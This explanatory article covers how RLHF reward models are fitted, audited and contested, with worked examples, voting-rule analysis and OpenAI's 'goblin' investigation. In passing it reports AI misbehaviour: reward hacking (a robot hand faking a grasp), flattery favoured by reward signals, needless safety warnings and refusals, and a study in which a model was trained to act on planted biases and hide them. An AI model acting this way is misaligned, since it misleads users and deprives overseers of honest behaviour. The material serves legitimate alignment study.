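# Auditing, contesting and revising the reward model in RLHF

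## What a reward model does and what it means to challenge one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, on human judgements about which of their answers are better. Developers use it for aims that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact, though most people can pick the more tactful of two replies. An influential 2017 experiment applied the idea to Atari games. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT in 2022, shortly before using much the same procedure for ChatGPT.

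Developers first use the human judgements to train a separate model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. They then train the language model, called the *policy* in this role, to produce answers with higher scores. Users see only the policy, so they complain about what it writes. But if it flatters them because flattery scores well, the fault lies in the reward model's scores, because training has worked as designed.

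The reward model captures what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it, so an investigator can examine each on its own. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) lists this separation among the method's advantages. As a rough guide, a bad answer with a low score suggests that training has not shaped the policy well enough, while one with a high score suggests a fault in the reward model.

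### From comparisons to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a standard recipe with three steps. Developers start with a model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on example questions and answers, so that it replies to a question instead of adding more questions. They then collect preference data by having the model write two or more answers to a prompt and a person (or another model) mark which is better, and they fit a reward model to many such records. In the last step, the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 to train the policy.

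A reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. The difficulty is that the preference data contain no numbers. A labeller records that answer A beat answer B, and nothing about by how much. Developers bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and ties the scores to the probability that a judge chooses one answer over the other:

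$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer scores 0.5 higher, about 62% of judgements should favour it, and if it scores 2 higher, about 88% should.

To fit the model, developers minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the recorded comparisons. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The comparisons that change the model most in training are therefore those where it scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

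Only differences between scores enter the formula. Add ten points to every answer to one prompt and the predicted preferences stay the same. So does the ideal policy for those scores, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). A score of 3.2 by itself carries no information about quality, and the complaint that an answer "scored too high" has content only as a comparison with some other answer to the same prompt. (The same freedom limits how much anyone can infer about a reward from data or behaviour.)

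The scores also depend on the comparisons used to train the reward model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that the reward model learns from human approval, which can differ from what is good. Labellers also see only a tiny sample of the texts a language model could write, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) singles out the resulting wrong scores on unfamiliar inputs as a basic weakness of the method.

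### From scores to a policy

If training simply maximised the score, the policy could drift into strange text where the reward model's extrapolations are worst. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the starting model. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The second term is the KL divergence. It takes the answers that the policy now writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was at the start. The number $\beta$ sets the price of that movement: a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to home, a small one lets it chase reward.

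This objective has an exact solution. Divide it by $-\beta$ and it becomes the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The divisor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer's probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so small scoring errors can greatly change the probabilities.

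Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the starting model writes equally often. The better one deserves a reward of 1.0 and the worse one 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Dividing the reward gap of 0.5 by $\beta$ gives 5, so the better answer ends up $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the worse one, a share of 99.3%. The average reward rises from 0.75 to nearly 1.0, and the KL penalty for this change is only 0.065.

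If the reward model overrates the worse answer by 0.6, that answer scores 1.1. The gap is now 0.1 in the wrong direction, the exponent is −1, and the policy ends up giving the better answer 26.9% of the time. The error looks modest in the predicted human choices, where the better answer's share falls from 62% to 47.5%. The policy would have reproduced those two percentages exactly with $\beta$ at 1, but with $\beta$ at 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power.

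The starting probabilities offer some protection, but a large enough error overwhelms them. For example, we can return to the correct scores and add a third answer, gibberish that the starting model writes once in a million attempts and that the reward model mistakenly scores at 3.0. The formula gives this answer 99.9% of the probability. A real training run would have to sample the gibberish before it could reinforce it, and real runs stop well short of the theoretical optimum, so the formula shows the direction and strength of the pull more than the exact end point. The failure does occur in practice, though. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare tokens (the word fragments from which models build text) because a quirk of reward-model training gives them high scores.

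### Reward hacking

Gibberish that scores highly is a case of *reward hacking*, which means earning high scores in ways that do not serve what the designers meant the reward to measure. In a well-known example, labellers watched two-dimensional renderings of a three-dimensional scene and rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the labellers' viewpoint, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case in which labellers could not see enough to give feedback properly.

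Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy reward, which is used in training, with the true reward, which is what people care about. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. In their example, a robot must clean three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or skips it.

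Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can act at random, as language models do, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Almost any imperfect reward therefore counts as hackable, and they acknowledge that their definition is conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the starting policy had.

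A reward can be wrong, and worth objecting to, without leading to hacking, as the two-answer example shows. Training on the scores with the +0.6 error lowers the average true reward from 0.75 to 0.63 while raising the average score, which counts as hacking by either definition. If the error had been +0.3, the better answer would still have scored higher, and training would have raised its probability to 88% and the average true reward to 0.94. That would be an improvement rather than hacking, but the policy would still give the worse answer about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% under correct scores. In practice nobody can look up the true reward, so arguments about whether a reward is wrong need other kinds of evidence.

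### When there are many rewards, or none that stands alone

A setup with one reward model and one policy fits the recipes of 2022 better than current ones. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts learned reward models with fixed checkers, such as unit tests for code or known solutions for mathematics problems. It also distinguishes reward models that return only a score from generative ones, which write a critique of the answer and derive the score from that. Developers combine these sources of reward. For example, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used both checkable reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

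OpenAI described its reward signals in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after it rolled back a GPT-4o update in April 2025. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification, and whether users like them. According to OpenAI, the choice of signals and their relative weights together shape the model's behaviour.

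The weights need as much scrutiny as the signals. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, and a second signal, drawn from user ratings, scores the flattering answer 1.2 points higher. If the developer adds the second signal at a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still leads by 0.14. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained model then picks it over the flattering answer 80% of the time. At a weight of 0.5, the candid answer falls 0.1 behind and is picked 27% of the time, although neither signal's scores have changed. Someone who tested only the signals could find that both serve their purposes and still miss the fault, which is in the reward mix, the set of signals together with their weights.

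In some recent recipes, developers train several specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then train a single final model to imitate them. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 was trained from nine specialists and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra from more than ten, though laboratories differ widely on whether to use this method. When a released model is trained this way, the behaviour users see may come from a reward that was never applied to that model.

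Direct preference optimisation (DPO) goes the other way and does without a separate reward model. Its inventors, Rafailov and colleagues, rearranged the formula for the optimal policy so that the reward stands alone on one side:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. What remains expresses human preferences through the policy's own probabilities. Developers can then fit the policy straight to the preference data, by minimising

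$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The penalty for drifting remains, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that it is implicit in the use of the starting model as a reference.

A DPO model still has an implied reward, which anyone with the right access can calculate. In the two-answer example, the probability of the better answer rose from 50% to 99.3%, which implies a reward of 0.1 × log(0.993/0.5), or about 0.07. The worse answer's implied reward is about −0.43, so the difference is 0.5, the same as the gap between the original scores. The calculation requires the probabilities that both the trained model and its starting point assign to each answer, so it can't be done through a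 chat service that returns only text. DPO also produces no separate reward model to test, so the preference data is the natural place to look for a fault.

### Auditing, contesting and revising

People can audit, contest or revise a reward, and it helps to distinguish the three. *Auditing* a reward means testing it systematically for faults, whoever does the testing. *Contesting* it means making a reasoned objection to someone who must answer and can order a change. *Revising* it means changing a reward model, a signal or the mix after a policy has trained on it.

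Auditing, contesting and revising can each happen without the others. A developer can audit its own reward model, find a bias and leave it in place. It can also revise the mix of reward signals on a hunch, with no audit or complaint. An outsider may have a well-founded objection, but voicing it is only criticism if nobody has a duty to hear it. Pressing the thumbs-down button under an answer does not count as contesting either, even if the click later feeds into a reward signal, because the user gives no reasons and nobody owes a reply. Even a perfect audit would leave some objections unanswered, such as the complaint that the developer asked the wrong people to label. Testing a reward model's accuracy against the labels cannot settle whose preferences should count, a question Leike and colleagues deliberately set aside.

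Much of what developers do about bad behaviour does not involve auditing, contesting or revising the reward model. Red-teaming means attacking the policy with prompts designed to bring out harmful answers. OpenAI lists it among its pre-launch checks, along with benchmark tests, hands-on sessions with experts and trials on a small share of users. All of these checks examine what the policy writes. Filters are separate programs that screen prompts or answers in the running product. A prompt patch adds an instruction to the system prompt, the text that the developer places ahead of the user's message. All three methods are far cheaper than a new round of training, and they may be the right response when the problem started outside training. For example, Lambert attributes early chat models' refusals to explain how to "kill" a computer process partly to deployment settings such as the system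 prompt.

None of them changes the reward model's scores. In the two-answer example with the +0.6 error uncorrected, red-teamers would discover that the policy gives the worse answer 73% of the time. A filter could block that answer and a prompt patch could discourage it, and users would be better off. But the reward model would still score the worse answer 1.1 and the better one 1.0, so training on those scores would push the next policy toward the worse answer too.

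Correcting the policy does not fix the error in the reward model. Suppose the developer fine-tunes the policy until it gives the right answer 90% of the time, then runs reinforcement learning again with the same reward. By the formula for the optimum, the share of right answers falls to 77%, because the correction changed $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ but left the error in $r$. The correction also covered only one prompt. A reward model scores whatever features of a text its training has tied to approval, so if it overrates one flattering answer, it probably overrates flattery in answers to thousands of other prompts that nobody has checked.

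DPO is a partial exception. The policy and the implied reward share the same weights, so fine-tuning a DPO model on a corrected answer also changes its implied reward for that answer. But the preference data don't change, and a developer who trains the next model on them will fit the same mistake again.

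## What makes a reward wrong

A claim that a reward is wrong can be checked only against a stated standard. There are at least five possible standards, and a reward can fail any one of them while meeting the other four. It can mispredict the judgements of the annotators who supplied its preference data, or depart from the developer's written specification. It can also reflect some groups' judgements and not others', favour answers that please people now and harm them later, or depend on information that the developer never intended it to have.

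### Five standards

Suppose someone asks why exercise is healthy. Annotators of every background prefer an answer about blood pressure and weight, but the reward model gives a higher score to one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The only fault here is that the scores don't match the annotators' preferences. The specification doesn't mention jargon, the reader isn't harmed, and the reward model received only the question and the answers as input.

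Reward models and people can disagree about features such as jargon and vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Overall, the automated judges (reward models and general chat models) disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time. However, these people had not annotated the reward models' training data, so some of the mismatch may be disagreement between two groups of people.

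Even a unanimous verdict is not safe. A reward model produces all its scores from one set of parameters, so training can sacrifice one comparison to fit many others. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a proof that a simple reward model, which only learns how to weight fixed features of the text, can rank two answers the opposite way from every single annotator. The proof assumes that the developer already has every annotator's view of every pair, so more labels would not help. (Quirks of particular words and leanings inherited from the underlying language model can also distort scores.)

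A reward model can also predict its annotators perfectly and still favor responses that break the rules. Suppose the specification bars swearing unless the user asks for it, but annotators of every background prefer jokes with a mild swear word. A reward model that predicts them accurately will score those jokes higher, and fitting the annotators better will make this fault worse. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied two public datasets of safety comparisons. They found that annotators often chose against written principles, and that reward models trained on such choices can closely reproduce this pattern.

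The specification doesn't always determine which reply should get the higher reward, because its principles can conflict. In an example from Buyl and colleagues, a user complains of tiredness, and the principles of being accurate, referring people to experts and reducing anxiety each favour a different reply. When the specification leaves the choice open, nobody can show that a reward departs from it.

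An example for the third standard comes from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which describes a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Its developer asks customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else. The reward model predicts their preferences correctly, and they lose nothing later by skipping the topic. We can assume that the specification doesn't mention financial aid. The poorer students wanted the information from the start, but the reward reflects other people's judgement of it. A reward model can also disadvantage a group over form rather than content, for instance by giving lower scores to text in its dialect.

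Delayed harm is different because it falls on the same people who liked the answer. Students of every income might prefer a full worked solution to a hint, and the specification might ask for complete answers. If the reward model favours the solution, the students may do well on their homework but fail the exam. Flattery may also cause delayed harm. In the rewriting experiment, the reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, though not always on the same pairs. But those people judged the answers immediately, and showing that flattery harms users later would require following them over time.

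Finally, suppose a reward model compares two equally good drafts of a cover letter, and its input includes the applicant's name. It prefers the formal draft for some names and the relaxed draft for others. Annotators of every background showed the same preferences, either draft would serve the applicant well, and the specification doesn't cover tone. The only objection is that the name should not have affected the reward.

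*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tests whether a reward model's scores depend on race and sex. The researchers changed only the demographic detail in a prompt and had a public reward model score the same answer under both versions. The scores were systematically higher when the prompt indicated a white or male person. This difference alone would not affect training, because an equal bonus for every answer to a prompt cancels out. But the reward model also favored answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was given, and that does train a policy to answer people differently. Similarly, a grader that should judge only a policy's answer should not change its score because of private reasoning it can see.

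### The 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A and 40% choose answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that scores A ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 above B predicts this split perfectly. But if the starting model writes both answers equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{4.05}$, or about 58, and the policy gives answer A 98.3% of the time. It is unclear whether the 40% have found an error or just disagree with the majority.

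Disagreement among annotators is common. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed about 73% of the time, and that a separate group, hired only for evaluation, agreed about 77% of the time. Random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time. If every prompt divided annotators to the same degree, 73% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84/16 on each prompt. A 60/40 split would produce only 52% agreement. Real averages mix easy prompts with contested ones. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces the contested ones in two datasets to causes such as answer length, formatting, personal taste, and whether and how to refuse, few of which look like careless mistakes.

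This supports the view that the minority merely disagrees. The reward model was trained to predict choices, and it did. More labels from the same population would reproduce the same split. Favouring A is also reasonable. If users divide as the annotators did, a policy that always writes A pleases 60% of them, while one that writes A 60% of the time and B otherwise pleases only 52%.

A vote doesn't record how much people know or how much they care. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, and the answers differ on a point of fact, the 40% may be the people who checked it. The minority may also have more at stake. If each person in the majority gains 0.1 points of satisfaction from getting A instead of B, and each person in the minority gains 1 point from getting B instead of A, then per hundred people, choosing A is worth 6 points and choosing B is worth 40. The votes would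 be the same if everyone cared equally, and comparisons alone generally cannot distinguish such populations (Halpern et al.).

Part of the minority's complaint is about training rather than the scores. The annotators split 60/40, but the policy almost always gives the majority's answer. With $\beta$ at 1, it would have written B, the minority's choice, 40% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a training penalty that makes the policy's mix of answers match the preferences that the reward model predicts. The policy has to match them only on prompts with no single correct answer, which is sensible, since it shouldn't give a false answer 40% of the time because 40% of annotators believed it. Many developers do the reverse by replacing the annotators' votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, so a 60/40 split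 and a 95/5 split produce the same label.

The split alone does not show that the reward is wrong. To show an error, the minority needs evidence from outside the vote, such as a fact-check of A, signs that the annotators were unlike the users, or some measure of what each side stands to lose. Without such evidence, its best complaint is about how the developer handles disagreement, including the choice of $\beta$.

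### What one score does to many annotators

When annotators disagree about more than two answers, fitting one score to their choices combines their preferences by a voting rule, often one that nobody chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects an annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction the annotator was following. They prove that a reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by *Borda count*, which here is an answer's average share of the vote against the other answers.

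The proof is short. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. At the best fit, a small change in any one score no longer reduces the loss, and for the Bradley-Terry loss this means that

$$\operatorname{average}_z\, P(y \succ z) \;=\; \operatorname{average}_z\, \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

for every answer $y$, with the average taken over all the candidate answers. The left side is the Borda count, and the right side increases with $r(y)$. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer, so real reward models follow it only approximately.

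If 80% of the customers in the Pell Grant example prefer the alternative to grant information, the grant information scores ln 4 = 1.39 lower, however much the other 20% need it. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference policy equally likely to give either answer, the optimal policy would mention the grant about once in a million answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues think that weighing the strength of preferences would work better here, but warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

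Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, has the reward model return a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range should be wide where hidden context divides the annotators, and stay wide however much data the developer collects. They tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without giving the reward model the criterion used for each comparison. In one version of the method, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for the mixture. The drop for the mixture shows that something outside the text was influencing the choices.

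The researchers also tried cautious scoring, which rates each answer by the bottom of its range. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The best model with cautious scoring did so 13.4% of the time and was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66.2% against 68.2%). Without cautious scoring, that same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary one.

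The division in this test was between two labelling instructions, which is clearer than most divisions between people. A wide range doesn't identify who disagrees or who is right. Scoring by the bottom of the range favours one side by giving the harshest judgements the most influence.

### Choosing a voting rule

The standard objection to seeking a fairer rule for combining people's preferences is that no rule can satisfy everyone. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recounts the theorem behind this objection, which Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. If everybody prefers A to B, the group ranking should place A above B, and the order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. With three or more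 options, a rule can meet all these conditions only if one person's preferences always prevail.

They also give an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known voting rules give three different winners from the same ballots. Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs uses head-to-head results, which form a cycle here because A beats B 12–11, B beats C 13–10, and C beats A 15–8. It drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins.

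Even so, some rules are better than others for a given purpose. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual way to avoid dictatorship is to relax the last condition and let other options affect the order of A and B. Borda count already does this, but it suits language models badly because they constantly produce near-copies of answers, which can change the ranking. Suppose the voters also consider a paraphrase of C and find it exactly as good as C. If a tie counts as half a win, B now has 37 wins and C has 36.5, so B overtakes C although no voter has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

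Rules for combining ratings also differ in how easily annotators can game them. If three people would honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6, and the developer takes the average, the first person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result stays at 6.

Instead of picking a single winner, a *maximal lottery* chooses answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture would beat it on average in a vote. For the 23 ballots, it picks B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, the Borda winner, only 9%. This would not help the minority in the 60/40 case, because if one answer beats every rival head to head, a maximal lottery always picks it. Separate models for different groups would help the minority more. Conitzer and colleagues discuss that option but worry about dividing people unnecessarily and about conflicts between the resulting systems.

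Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't excuse a developer from defending its rule for aggregating preferences. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make the aggregation step explicit, which would also help people who object to it. Someone who objects that the rule lets a paraphrase change the winner has a reasoned complaint, even though every alternative has its own faults.

### Whose opinions reward models reward

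A reward model's scores also depend on whose preferences it learned from. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven open reward models between March and November 2024, including Beaver, Starling, UltraRM and three from the OpenAssistant project. One test used 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question and converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey. She then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 groups, defined by 12 traits such as age, income and party, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). A second test used PRISM, a dataset of 27,172 conversations between language models and people from many parts of the world.

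The level of agreement depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of two OpenAssistant models built on the language model Pythia. But the seven models tended to rank the groups similarly. In the Pew data, the average correlation between their rankings was 0.67 (1 means an identical order), with 0.91 for income bands, 0.83 for political parties and only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models matched best with people from the American South with less formal education, and worse with some religious groups and people at the political extremes.

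By contrast, the models differed on tests of stereotyping. UltraRM did well on a set of questions designed to draw out answers that blame a stereotyped group, but on another test it favoured stereotyped sentences over ones that contradicted the stereotype. Beaver often favoured the stereotyped answer on the first test and had no clear preference on the second.

Elle also tried to steer the scores by adding a description of a person before each survey question. The description was a short biography (effect size 0.086), an instruction to answer as a member of the group (0.148), or a survey question about the trait with its answer (0.064). All three effects were small. The paper describes almost none of the effects as statistically significant but later reports p < 0.001 for all three prompt styles. With thousands of comparisons, even a tiny shift can reach that threshold, so the effect sizes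 are more informative. Most models also matched the target group better without the description.

Scoring survey replies is quite different from scoring chat answers, and Elle did not train policies to see whether they would pick up the same leanings. A poor match with a group's opinions also doesn't prove a reward wrong by every standard. A developer whose specification requires neutrality on contested questions would not want any group's survey answers to score highest, and could reasonably consider a close match with public opinion a fault.

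## Tracing a behaviour back to the reward

Suppose a chatbot ends its instructions for boiling an egg with advice to consult a professional. This bad habit does not show that any reward is wrong. The starting model may have added such warnings just as often, in which case reinforcement learning did not cause them. Even if the habit grew during training, it has at least four possible causes, each needing a different fix.

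The reward model may score the egg answer higher with the warning than without it, although people prefer the plain answer. Or it may score ordinary answers accurately and fail only on unusual ones. For example, it might overrate a full page of warnings, which the policy produced during training but no labeller saw. The cause may also be another signal, such as a safety grader that gives points for every warning and outweighs a reward model that correctly scores the plain answer higher. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the flattering GPT-4o update that it rolled back.

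Alternatively, every signal may score the plain egg answer higher. The policy may have learned to add warnings to medical answers, where they were rightly rewarded, and carried the habit over to cooking. In that case the reward is right, but the policy has generalised wrongly from it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from a video game. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. The agent was never rewarded for running past a coin, so checking the scores would not reveal the fault.

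### How to tell the causes apart

An investigator can start by rescoring pairs of answers to the same prompt, one with the warning and one without. The two answers should match in everything else, or a difference in score may reflect length or tone. People judge which answer is better, and the investigator scores both with every reward signal. If people prefer the answer with the warning, the reward has predicted their preference correctly, and the objection has to rest on another standard, such as the written specification. If they prefer the plain answer, the scores point to a cause. The table shows whether the answer people preferred gets the higher score.

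| Cause | Reward model, ordinary pairs | Reward model, pairs from the trained policy | All signals, weighted and added, same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model mis-scores the behaviour | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Reward model fails on unusual answers | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Another signal outweighs the reward model | Better | Better | Worse |
| Policy learned the wrong lesson | Better | Better | Better |

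An investigator who draws the pairs only from the starting model can miss the behaviour. Suppose the starting model writes the page of warnings once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise gives the plain answer, and the reward model scores the page 1.5 points higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained policy writes the page 99.7% of the time, because the high score outweighs the low starting probability, as in the gibberish example. An investigator who samples 1,000 answers from the starting model has less than a 10% chance of seeing the page even once, but would find it in almost every answer from the trained policy.

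Rescoring shows which answers the signals favour, but not whether the signals caused the habit. To find that out, the developer has to retrain the policy from the same starting point without the suspect signal and see whether the habit returns. Rescoring is still needed to show whether that signal was at fault. If the egg warnings spread from medical questions, for example, removing the medical grader would end them even though that grader never mis-scored anything.

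If a habit persists when training is rerun without a signal, that signal may still have contributed to it. If two signals each score an answer 0.3 points higher with the warning, the other signals score both answers equally, and both answers start out equally likely, the trained policy adds the warning 99.8% of the time. Without one of the two signals, it still does so 95% of the time, so someone who removed them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

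### OpenAI's goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a mostly harmless habit to one of its reward signals. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the search. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

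Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they clustered. ChatGPT offered a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", making the word about 78 times as frequent in a Nerdy response as in any other. The system prompt alone could have caused this clustering, but the word seemed to become more common with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it.

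OpenAI's researchers then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the possibility that answers mentioning goblins score higher only because they come from higher-scoring tasks. It does not isolate the effect of the word "goblin", because an answer that mentions one is probably more playful throughout, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. OpenAI does not report a stricter test, which would replace "goblin" with a duller noun in the same answer and score both versions.

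The signal applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in answers without it. To see whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked how often both words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. The rates rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. OpenAI concluded that the policy had learned the habit where it was rewarded and carried it over to other answers. If so, the habit had two of the four causes, because the signal mis-scored answers under the Nerdy prompt and the policy applied the wrong lesson everywhere else.

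The habit could also spread without further reward, because developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Once examples of a tic are in the data, removing the reward signal no longer removes the habit.

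OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the signal from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

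There is good evidence that the Nerdy signal contributed to the goblin mentions, but OpenAI does not report repeating the training without it. The mentions rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, which fits the idea that the habit spread from Nerdy training but would also fit a common cause, such as goblins in fine-tuning data that both conditions shared. The drop after March is inconclusive because retiring the personality also removed a prompt that encouraged goblin mentions. Since OpenAI both removed the signal and filtered the data, a later model without goblins would not show which measure worked. OpenAI could reasonably act without this proof, because it loses little by dropping a signal for a retired personality. If the signal had also made answers more accurate, it would have been worth measuring how many of the goblin mentions it caused.

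### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Nobody knew the true cause of the goblins beforehand, so OpenAI's conclusion can't be checked against a known answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a case where the cause was known. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, for instance that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate even when it doesn't belong in the dish. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases, and then to hide that it was doing so.

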